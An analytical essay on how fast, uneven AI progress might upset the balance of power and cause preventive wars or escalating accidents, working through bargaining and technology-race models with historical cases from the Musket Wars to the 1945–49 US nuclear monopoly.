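# Rapid Technological Change, the Balance of Power and the Spread of Local Accidents

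## What the claim says and the terms it needs

For most of modern history, no great power could conquer all the others without sacrificing more than it was willing to, and the rules for relations between states developed around that fact. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and security now doubt that this arrangement will last. They worry that if technology changes quickly, unevenly and unpredictably, some states may pull ahead of others before diplomats and generals have adjusted. In such an unsettled world, one accident or border clash could do damage thousands of kilometres away.

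That worry contains two claims. The first is that technological change of this kind can break the balance of power, and the second is that a single mishap can then spread beyond the region where it happened. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone who expects AI to make one country dominant may also expect that country to keep local quarrels small, and an escaped laboratory virus could cross borders even if the balance of power had not changed.

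### Balance, order and shifts in power

A balance of power is a distribution of capabilities in which no state can expect to dominate the others without unacceptable losses. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, for instance, Europe had five great powers, and none could expect to beat a coalition of the other four.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains why the words "at an acceptable cost" matter. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on how its soldiers, tanks and aircraft compared with the invader's, and so ultimately on its population, economy and allies. Nuclear weapons ended that dependence. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

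North Korea's protection depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines are the standard example, because an attacker who destroys every airfield and missile silo still faces the missiles at sea. A balance of power can therefore rest on comparable armies or on the near-certainty of ruinous retaliation, and a technology that makes the armies unequal may leave the ability to retaliate intact. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines how controls built into AI chips could support agreements between states. It draws a similar distinction between a guarantee that AI development will not change the balance among major states and a weaker guarantee that it will not undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent, even if the overall balance shifts.

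*Technology and the Shifting Balance of Power*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, objects that the phrase "balance of power" does not describe the rivalry between the United States and China, because both pursue superiority rather than parity. But a balance depends on what the two governments can do, not on what they want, so it can persist while both try to end it. Still, a balance that nobody is trying to keep is probably easier to lose.

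International order means the rules, institutions, alliances and settled expectations through which states manage their relations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, was part of this order. Order can weaken without a change in the balance of power. When the United States left the treaty in 2002, it did not gain the ability to disarm Russia, although Fearon thinks the withdrawal contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

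A power shift is a change in how well each side would do in a war against the other. For example, Azerbaijan adopted drones early, and they helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. Economic growth counts as a power shift only if it changes the likely outcome of a war. A large enough power shift gives one state a decisive advantage, which means it can impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 fell well short of that, since the Soviet Union kept its hold on eastern Europe throughout. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals about its AI, describes a still stronger condition, in which the leading state can also keep its advantage indefinitely.

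### Deliberate wars and unintended accidents

A preventive war is begun to avoid a worse position later, while a pre-emptive war is begun because an enemy attack is thought to be imminent. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massed near the border. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was a single raid rather than a war, but the reasoning was preventive, since Iraq had no bomb and was not about to get one. The reasoning behind the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was also preventive. Leaders act on their beliefs about shifts in power, which can be wrong. The invaders in 2003 meant to remove a large arsenal of chemical and biological weapons that turned out not to exist.

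Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, attributes both preventive and pre-emptive attacks to commitment problems. In such a problem, a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger.

A mishap is an accident, malfunction, false alarm or unauthorised act that no government intended. The World Economic Forum (2018) retells one from 26 September 1983, when a siren went off in a Soviet early-warning bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen. The United States had launched nothing, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, and no escalation followed. Escalation is an increase in the violence, geographical extent or number of parties in a conflict. The Korean War escalated without a mishap. North Korea invaded the South on purpose in June 1950, and the war drew in the United States within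 days and China by the autumn. The claim about accidents concerns mishaps that lead to escalation, so neither case is an example of it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A single system that could prepare a tax return, find the fault in a power station's software and plan an army's supplies would be a candidate, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beats everyone. Definitions vary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AGI to perform at least as well as the most competent humans, and reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that level. Fearon deliberately uses "AGI" for everything from present-day language models to superintelligence, because people have claimed revolutionary military effects for all of them. Writers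 who disagree about how AGI will affect the balance of power may therefore be describing different systems.

### What "technological variance" covers

"Technological variance" is shorthand for three things: the gap in capability between states, uncertainty about what a technology will do, and the speed at which both change. It is not an established term in international relations. The closest scholarly phrase is probably the "large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power" that Powell studies, which covers gap and speed but not uncertainty. Powell deliberately leaves uncertainty out because he treats wars caused by what two sides do not know about each other as a different problem from wars caused by promises they cannot keep. The shorthand is convenient, but it can hide which of the three is causing harm.

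A small invented case shows how the parts come apart. Take two neighbours, Eastland and Westland, each with a shield against missiles. Each shield stops 40 missiles in every 100, both governments know it, and the figure has not moved for years. Now change one thing at a time:

- Give Eastland a shield that stops 80, and suppose both countries have known this and lived with it for decades. The gap is wide, but nobody is in doubt and nothing is moving.
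- Leave both shields at 40, but suppose neither country has tried its shield against the newest missiles, so that experts' guesses run from 10 to 70. Only uncertainty has grown.
- Let both shields improve together, in full view, from 40 to 80 in one year. Neither side has pulled ahead, yet war plans and treaty limits drawn up for the old figure no longer fit.

The faster the change, the further behind a delay also leaves a country. A country that starts six months late is 20 points behind at a rate of 40 points a year, but only one point behind at 2 points a year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress becomes explosive.

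Uncertainty is especially hard to eliminate with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same systems and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

Reducing one part of the danger can increase another. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, murky period before AGI arrives, when states misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race could make the world safer by shortening this period. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage blames the pace itself, which pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. The two disagree about policy, but both could be right about the causes of danger, because a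 race could be dangerous both for its speed and because nobody can see who is winning.

The pace of technical change differs from the pace of decisions in a crisis, though writers often conflate the two. Semafor reported in July 2026 that leading Chinese researchers had warned that AI was speeding up decision-making cycles, which had "reduced the scope for diplomacy". That warning is about how long leaders have to think once a crisis has started. A country could make crisis decisions very quickly using technology that had not changed in twenty years.

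### The causal chain

Together, the two claims describe a chain of five steps, each of which requires something different to be true. Technology changes, relative power or beliefs about it change, institutions lag behind, a mishap occurs, and the mishap spreads.

The first link matters only if an invention is used outside the laboratory. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude that first aided commercial navigation and later exposed distant countries to European navies. The Atlantic Council's *Emerging Technologies New Challenges To Global Stability* (2020) draws the same parallel with the steam engine. But the national security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often named adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary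 of the Navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

Next, the change has to favour some states over others, or leaders have to think that it does. If rivals quickly copy the invention or find a cheap countermeasure, relative power barely changes. There is some historical reason to doubt that technology often shifts power in this way. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts in power "exceedingly rare". However, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that fear alone of a rival's coming breakthrough could move a state to attack, even if the breakthrough were a fantasy.

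Institutions lag when treaties, alliances, war plans and crisis procedures still fit the old distribution of power after it has changed. ISPI and the Brookings Institution (2020), in a joint report on the race for technological supremacy, judged the international community unprepared to assess or manage the risk. *Epilogue* (2020), which closes an issue of the journal *Orbis* on technology and national security, adds that the rules of the international system are changing along with the tools available to states. In a thought experiment by Pruet and colleagues, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans would not yet have made its first deployment. The science would be fifty years ahead of where it was expected to be when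 that boat retired. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it also depends on the first link, because slow adoption by navies would leave more time to update treaties and plans.

Mishaps happen in calm periods and tense ones. The fourth link adds something only if the new technology makes them more frequent or the unsettled balance makes governments find them more frightening. The false alarm of 1983 came in a bad year for Soviet-American relations, but one sceptical officer was enough to keep it from escalating.

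The last link requires that the damage spread beyond the region and that whoever could contain it fail to do so. Alliances, retaliation and fear can carry a clash from one country to the next, while a virus or a piece of self-copying software can cross a border by itself.

Any of these links can break while the others hold. If, for illustration, each has a four-in-five chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds about one time in three. That should temper confident predictions of disaster, but it is less reassuring than it seems. A very fast technology affects several links at once, so they do not hold or fail independently. Harm can also occur without the whole chain, because a government that fears a power shift may start a preventive war before any accident happens.

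### The main positions

Some writers, including Aschenbrenner and Brundage, expect AI to upset the balance of power. They think progress may come so fast that a short lead, or the fear of one, will unsettle deterrence before anybody can adapt. Others expect nuclear deterrence and slow adoption to preserve the balance. Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". A third group sees politics as the cause of war and technology as at most its instrument. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* states this view in its title. It gains some support from Powell's reading of 1939, in which Britain went to war because it had come to understand what Hitler wanted and would not grant it.

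## How a fast shift in power can lead to war

Two countries that fight for three years over a province and then sign a treaty dividing it could have signed the same treaty on the first day and kept their soldiers, money and factories. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war between sensible governments, which is why they don't settle first when both know that fighting will harm them both. A leader's expectation of gaining from war doesn't solve the puzzle, because some settlement should have been better still for both sides.

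In Fearon's example, two people can share $100 if they agree how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. More generally, suppose A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B shares cA and cB of the prize. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting, and B prefers peace as long as A's share is below p + cB.

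The range of deals that both countries would prefer to war is therefore as wide as their combined losses from fighting, whichever country is stronger. A country that would win nine wars out of ten can demand a bigger share, but a large, stable gap in power, like Eastland's long-standing lead in missile shields, gives neither side a reason to fight.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why governments fail to reach a deal that would avoid war. First, each knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has a motive to bluff. Second, no court can hold a state to its promises, which can cause war even when both sides agree exactly on who is stronger now and who will be stronger later. He is less persuaded by a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, because governments can pay each other or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did over construction contracts.

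### A two-year example

Suppose A and B dispute a province that yields revenue worth 1 this year and 1 next year. If they fight, the winner takes all the revenue still to come, and each side pays its own cost of fighting once. A is declining, so it would win a war this year with probability pH and a war next year with the lower probability pL. Both governments know all these numbers, neither likes or dislikes gambling, and both value next year's revenue as much as this year's.

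If A fights now, it can expect 2pH − cA. If it keeps the peace, the most B can do this year is hand over the entire revenue, worth 1. Next year B will be stronger. It could fight then and expect 1 − pL − cB, so it will not settle for less, which leaves A with at most pL + cB. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + pL + cB to A, and A fights now if

2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1.

Let pH be 0.8 and let war cost each side 0.1. The result then depends on how far A's chances fall.

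| | A's chance falls to 0.3 | A's chance falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| War this year is worth | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Most A can get in peace this year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Most A can get in peace next year | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Most A can get from peace in total | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2pH − pL − (cA + cB) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Result | War | Peace can hold |

Even when A's chance of winning falls to 0.3, both sides could do better with a deal than with war. B could let A have 0.8 of the revenue in each of the two years. A would get 1.6 in total, more than the 1.5 it expects from war, and B would get 0.4, more than the 0.3 it expects from a war this year. But next year B could expect 0.6 from fighting, so it would have no reason to accept 0.2. A foresees this and attacks, although both sides would have been better off if B could have committed to the deal.

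A's starting advantage also matters, because a state that is barely ahead has little to gain by fighting before its lead disappears. If A's chance of winning this year were only 0.6, the sum could not exceed 1 even if its chance next year fell to zero.

The calculation also assumes that A gets the best terms available next year. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands and leaves its rival only just willing to accept. A would then get 0.4 next year when pL is 0.5, and peace would be worth 1.4, so A would fight in that case too. If the inequality holds, no offer that B can credibly make will prevent war, but even if it fails, peace depends on how the two states bargain.

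### What the declining state is afraid of

In the example, A fights this year to avoid the settlement it would get next year. If A lets this year pass, the two governments settle next year without fighting, and A gets 0.4 or less. This differs from the usual explanation of preventive war, which is that the state that expects to become weaker fears a later attack.

Fearon applies this to the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to bargain much harder with the United States, which relied on imports, though it would not have invaded. He adds that A's weakness of will is part of the problem. If A could commit to fighting next year rather than giving way, B would win no concessions from its new strength, and A would have no reason to fight now.

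The rising state could also protect itself by giving away some of the strength it is about to gain. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that acquired territory let its rivals acquire some too, in this way. Technical skill is harder to hand over than territory, although a government could share a design or let inspectors in.

Real governments don't fit several of the example's assumptions. Leaders may gain from a war while other people suffer the harm. Fearon thinks this possibility is important but sets it aside. Powell adds a version in which a faction fights abroad because victory would help it stay in office, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle.

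### Size, speed and persistence

Powell turned this reasoning into a general condition. Bargaining fails if the amount the rising state could secure by fighting increases from one period to the next by more than the value that peace would save. With pL at 0.3, B could secure 0.3 this year and 0.6 next year, an increase of 0.3, while war would destroy only 0.2, so bargaining fails. With pL at 0.5, the increase is 0.1, and peace can hold.

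The same condition applies to pre-emptive war. A government that talks instead of striking gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which is a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes war. European leaders in July 1914 saw an extreme advantage in attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

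The more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift in power needed to cause it. For a permanent shift between patient governments, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half, the fall would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. This is probably the simplest argument that second-strike capability keeps declining states from attacking, since a nuclear exchange would destroy far more than half of the prize. The argument fails if the attacker believes it can destroy the other side's weapons first.

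Speed matters because a slow shift gives the rising state many years to make concessions. But Krainin (2015) finds that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist. Suppose the province yields the same revenue each year for ten years, war costs each side half a year's revenue, and A, the declining state, starts with a 0.8 chance of winning. War now is then worth 7.5 years' revenue to A. If A's chance falls once, to 0.7, and stays there, peace can be worth as much as 7.8, so A need not attack. If it falls by 0.1 a year for three years and then stays at 0.5, peace is worth at most 7.0, and A attacks.

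Krainin also finds that a shift in power may lead to war only after a delay, so a few years of peace don't prove that a declining power has accepted its position. His result makes it somewhat less reassuring that, as Monteiro and Debs remark, large, rapid economic shifts are exceedingly rare.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. A government has to spend money every year on the forces that deter its rival. If that spending is high enough and would continue indefinitely, the government may prefer to attack once in the hope of removing the threat for good. A technology that makes recent weapons obsolete would increase the spending.

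### When the timing of the shift is uncertain

The models so far assume that everybody knows when power will shift, but states seldom know this about a rival's weapons programme. B would have no reason to start building a weapon if A could see the work and was sure to attack before it was finished. If B can hide the work, it has a reason to try, and A has a reason to suspect programmes that may not exist. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled this problem in 2010. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) describes the result as one in which B may or may not try to build the weapon, A may or may not attack, and neither can be sure what the other will do. The 2003 invasion of Iraq looks like the kind of mistake that this uncertainty makes possible.

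Bas and Coe model a later stage, in which each state knows that the other is trying to get the weapon but not when it will succeed. In each period, a state without the weapon has some chance of getting it. The state that has it can accept a deal or go to war before its rival catches up. It fights only if the rival is likely enough to succeed soon and the loss of its monopoly would shift power by more than the combined costs of war.

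Some invented figures illustrate the second requirement. Suppose a state with a monopoly on a weapon has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, which falls to 50 percent once its rival has the weapon too. War would cost each side a tenth of the prize every year from then on, and next year's revenue is worth 90 percent of this year's. Under Bas and Coe's condition, the state attacks if the rival's chance of getting the weapon is above about 11 percent a year. At 5 percent it waits, even though the eventual shift in power would be just as large.

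Waiting makes sense because the leading state gives less weight to the harm of a war in five years than to the harm of a war now. But waiting is risky if the rival's chance of success rises each year, because the leading state may plan to attack near the end and then find that the rival has finished early. The rival therefore has good reason to hide its progress, even when everybody knows that the programme exists.

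Their model also includes the fear of a future war, which Fearon's excludes. Either side might get the weapon first and then attack to protect its lead, so a state can reasonably worry about such an attack as well as a bad future peace. In some cases it will fight before either side has the weapon. Bas and Coe suggest Israel and Egypt in June 1967 as an example. They draw on historians who think Israel feared a strike on its nuclear programme, but acknowledge that other historians dispute this.

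But uncertainty can also make war less likely. Most inventions change little, so when nobody knows what the next important technology will be, the best guess is that any new one will change little too. Bas and Coe conclude that governments then have little reason to fight over it. The dangerous periods are when everybody can see what is coming and knows that it will matter.

Fearon makes a related point about technologies that make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. Governments that care above all about survival should find wars fought with such technologies less attractive, which leaves more room for a deal. Of the three parts of technological variance, then, the gap and the speed contribute most to commitment problems, while uncertainty can make war more or less likely.

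### Muskets in New Zealand

Bas and Coe's clearest example comes from the early nineteenth century, when European traders and whalers began to stop on the northern coast of New Zealand. The Māori tribes there acquired muskets before the tribes further south. Until then, fighting between tribes had been occasional, local and mostly limited to short periods in summer. The tribes with muskets set out to destroy, enslave or drive away their neighbours. The Musket Wars lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter.

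In Bas and Coe's reading, the northern tribes knew that the ships would soon trade elsewhere and that their own advantage in muskets would not last. The tribes without muskets could not credibly promise not to use them once they got them, so the armed tribes attacked while they still had the advantage.

Opportunism could also explain these events. Muskets made attacks less dangerous for the attackers, who didn't have to come close, and potatoes, another European import, gave war parties food for long journeys. A tribe that expected its monopoly on muskets to last might still have raided its neighbours, though perhaps less urgently. The case shows that unequal access to a weapon can lead to terrible wars, but it is weaker evidence that the fear of losing the advantage caused them.

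### The American monopoly of 1945–49

The prospect of losing a monopoly on a weapon does not always lead to preventive war. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, President Truman wrote himself a note about stockpiling them that included the words "drop one on Stalin". Historians have found that senior officials in his administration seriously considered a preventive attack. But the United States did nothing to stop the Soviet Union from getting its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

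One explanation is that war would have been too difficult and destructive. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, it had too few bombs for its long list of Soviet targets, and it didn't know enough about the Soviet programme to destroy it in a precise raid. Soviet forces could also have done enormous damage in Europe. Historians who doubt this say the United States built up its forces in only two years after 1950 and could have done so from 1946. Some of them think moral objections mattered more. An unprovoked attack would probably have killed millions of civilians, and officials didn't expect the public to support it.

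Bas and Coe add that American leaders thought they had more time. U.S. intelligence agencies expected a Soviet test by about 1953 and saw only a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. They underestimated Soviet spying, and some analysts wrongly believed that the United States controlled the supply of bomb material. In Bas and Coe's account, the Americans put off a difficult decision about whether to attack, and the Soviets finished earlier than expected. The test did not give the United States an opportunity to attack either, because the Soviets had delayed it until they had material for more bombs.

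This explains why the American build-up came after the test and not before it, which is a point in its favour. But Bas and Coe accept that their model cannot show whether high costs alone would have been enough to prevent war, and if the opportunity to attack never comes, a delayed war looks the same as a rejected one. The two-year example suggests that costs may well have been enough. The United States had too few bombs to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, so an immediate war would have had a modest chance of success and high costs, both of which push the sum below 1.

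The peace that followed does look like the kind a declining state would fear. Soviet leaders had been careful not to provoke the United States too far while only the Americans had the bomb. In 1950, with a bomb of their own, they approved North Korea's invasion of the South and later China's entry into the war.

The absence of a war in 1949 therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it exposes a weakness, which is that the theory is hard to refute with a single case. The expected losses from war, the expected timing of the shift and the size of the initial advantage can each explain why peace held, and nobody can measure any of them well from the archives.

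### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have sometimes used force when rivals tried to build nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. He still describes such attacks as relatively rare, though governments have seriously considered others.

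In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps assembled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or become aggressive in other ways. A past violent conflict between the two also made an attack more likely. Other researchers reproduced that last estimate using the original data and code, but did not check whether it holds under different methods.

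These results support part of the commitment argument. Governments do act against other states' future power, and they will give up a good deal to do so. But hostility matters a great deal in the data, while in the two-year example it makes no difference as long as B will use its new leverage. Britain and France have had nuclear weapons for decades without tempting each other to attack, presumably because neither expects much harm from the other's bombs.

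The attacks are also limited as evidence because most of them happened during wars already under way, according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public. A country that bombs an enemy's reactor in the middle of a war has not gone to war because of the reactor. Good Authority lists only two attacks in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria, but its count predates the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. The raids on Iraq and Syria were much smaller operations than an attempt to defeat either state would have been. They are the closest precedent for an attack on a rival's AI project, and they suggest that a raid is considerably more likely than an invasion.

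### How often preventive motives are enough

Sceptics point out that many shifts in power have passed without war. Randall Schweller, in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, thought the outcome depended on the form of government. He argued that declining authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one. Democracies had instead formed defensive alliances, built up their own forces or come to terms with the rising state.

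*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous* (Lee, 2006) offers a military explanation and tests it on twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. Lee argues that war is likely when the declining state plans for a war of manoeuvre, which aims at a quick victory, and that the shift passes peacefully when it plans for a war of attrition. This fits the commitment problem, because a government that expects a quick victory puts its present chance of winning high and its costs low, and both raise the sum in the inequality. Military plans may therefore be one source of those estimates.

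In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke makes a more fundamental objection. He argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute ends in war is close to random. If he is right, even someone with perfect knowledge of a power shift could estimate only the probability of war.

Defenders of the theory can answer that it predicts peace in most cases, because most shifts are too small, too slow or too uncertain to make war worthwhile. They can also point to many wars that fit the theory. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war". *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) adds China's intervention in Korea in 1950, Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Israel in 1956 and the United States in 2003 were both democracies,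 so Schweller's rule about democracies looks too strong.

Researchers may undercount preventive wars because governments disguise them. The political scientist Jack Levy points out that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that Russia would take the blame.

The long list has its own weakness, which is that almost any attack by a worried government can look preventive afterwards. Leaders who want a neighbour's land also tend to say that time is running out. To settle whether an attack was preventive, historians would need evidence of whether the leaders would have stayed at peace if they had expected the balance of power to hold. Such evidence is scarce, but enough records survive of Germany's decision in 1939 and Japan's in 1941 for historians to look for it.

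## How uncertainty about a new technology leads to miscalculation

In the two-year example, A and B go to war although they agree exactly on who would win this year and next. Disagreement can also cause war, even if power is not shifting. Suppose two states dispute a province and each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning it by force. At least one of them is wrong, because the true chances cannot add up to more than 100 percent. If war would cost each side 5 percent of the province's value, each expects 55 percent from fighting and will accept no less in a settlement. Together they demand at least 110 percent, so no division satisfies both.

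If war would cost each side 15 percent instead, each would accept 45 percent, and they could split the province evenly without either changing its mind about who would win. No deal exists when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent plus the combined costs of war. Here the estimates add up to 120 percent, so a deal becomes possible once war costs each side at least 10 percent.

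The excess is at most 100 points, so if a war would destroy as much as the whole prize is worth, as a nuclear war would, optimism about winning cannot by itself rule out a deal. As with a declining state, though, this restraint fails if a government believes it can destroy the other side's nuclear weapons first.

### Why sensible governments can both be optimistic

The historian Geoffrey Blainey made this explanation of war famous, and political scientists call it mutual optimism. But if B would fight only when its secret information is good, then B's willingness to fight should make A less confident. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in 2007 that two rational governments therefore could not go to war out of mutual optimism.

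Debs (2020) argues in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* that a government may fight because it expects to win, or because it cares so much about the dispute that it will fight even if it expects to lose. Its enemy then can't tell whether it is confident or merely determined. When Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. Debs thinks Russian officials doubted that they would win but preferred war anyway, so their willingness to fight gave Germany little reason to reconsider. Boasts about a quick victory are no more informative, since leaders make them to motivate troops whatever they privately believe.

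*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar 2011) gives a different answer, based on bargaining. Suppose A can make B one offer to divide a prize, and B will fight if it refuses. B has a 70 percent chance of winning if it is strong and a 40 percent chance if it is weak, and only B knows which it is. If they fight, each side loses the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize. B will therefore accept 60 percent of the prize if it is strong and 30 percent if it is weak.

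A can guarantee peace by offering 60, which leaves it with 40. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when B is weak, but when B is strong there is a war, which is worth 20 to A. If A thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, the low offer is worth 45 on average, so A makes it and accepts an even chance of war. A does better on average with the low offer as long as it thinks the chance that B is strong is below 60 percent.

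Now suppose B has a new weapon that may or may not work, so B's chance of winning is either 90 percent or 20 percent. A does better with the low offer as long as it puts the chance that B is strong below about 78 percent. A will take the gamble even if it thinks B is probably strong, because the safe offer would require it to give up so much more.

This supports only a weaker version of Blainey's claim. A is optimistic that B will accept its offer, not that A would win a war, and only A is uncertain. But one government's uncertainty is enough to cause a war that both sides would have avoided if they had known the same facts.

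### Why new weapons widen the disagreement

Governments find it harder to judge a new weapon than a familiar one because it has no record from earlier wars and its effect depends on how an army uses it. When France went to war with Prussia in 1870, it had an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse. The army had kept it so secret that few crews had trained with it, and commanders mostly used it like artillery, at ranges where it did little harm. French generals could have badly misjudged the gun's value, and so could a Prussian spy with a perfect drawing of it.

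States also mislead each other about what they have. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recall that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 of factories producing missiles "like sausages". Four years later, the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles and the United States had 40. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, but avoided public tests to hide its progress from other countries.

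Secrecy about a new technology can produce mutual optimism by leaving each side with different information. If Eastland and Westland know equally little about how their untested missile shields would perform, they have no reason to disagree about the likely outcome of a war. They start to disagree when each sees only its own test results. This may be a particular problem with AI, whose capabilities are hard to measure even for its developers.

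### Cutting corners to win a race

Uncertainty also affects how carefully states develop a technology. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later calculations made this look very unlikely, but some physicists were still worried when they tested the first bomb in July 1945.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models this kind of choice. Two states compete to be first to use a technology that would give the winner a lasting advantage. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. Each can see the other's level and has some chance of moving up in each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win but more likely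 to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, the technology is safe and always works.

A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race reduces a state's payoff by somewhere between 0 and 1, an amount the paper calls "enmity". Enmity would be low for Britain if the United States won, and much higher for Russia.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. Each has a 25 percent chance of learning more in each period, and the leader's weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. What the states do depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

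- Below about 17 percent, both states deploy it at every stage.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can afford to wait while the leader uses its weaker version, but both deploy the powerful version if the laggard catches up.
- Above about 20 percent, both can afford to wait, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up.

Suppose researchers then cut the risk of the powerful version from 25 percent to 15 percent. If nothing else in the example changes, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 16 percent, because both states now deploy a version they had been avoiding. Even cutting the risk to just above 5 percent would leave the race slightly more dangerous than it was at the start. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a cyclist rides faster after putting on a helmet.

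The result assumes that the researchers improve only the powerful version, and the safer outcome at 25 percent occurs only if each state expects the other to show restraint. If both states already deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, further safety improvements always help. States are more likely to do this when enmity is high, so safety knowledge can be most useful to the most reckless competitors.

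*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* discusses a related model, which the research group Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive tool with Trager. In that model too, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but the group considers a net increase in risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It seems sensible to read the numerical example the same way. The example shows that safety research can backfire, but gives little idea of how often it would.

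### What rivals know about each other's progress

Emery-Xu and colleagues model a technology race between two states that may not know how far the other has progressed. Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces its performance in the race by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus the level of enmity if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

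The model also includes decisiveness, the paper's term for how reliably better performance wins. If decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal. If it is extremely high, the state that performs better always wins, however small its lead.

In that extreme case, when both states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the race has a 75 percent chance of ending in disaster. With the same enmity, the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent if the gap is 0.6, and the leader takes no risk if the gap is 0.8 or more.

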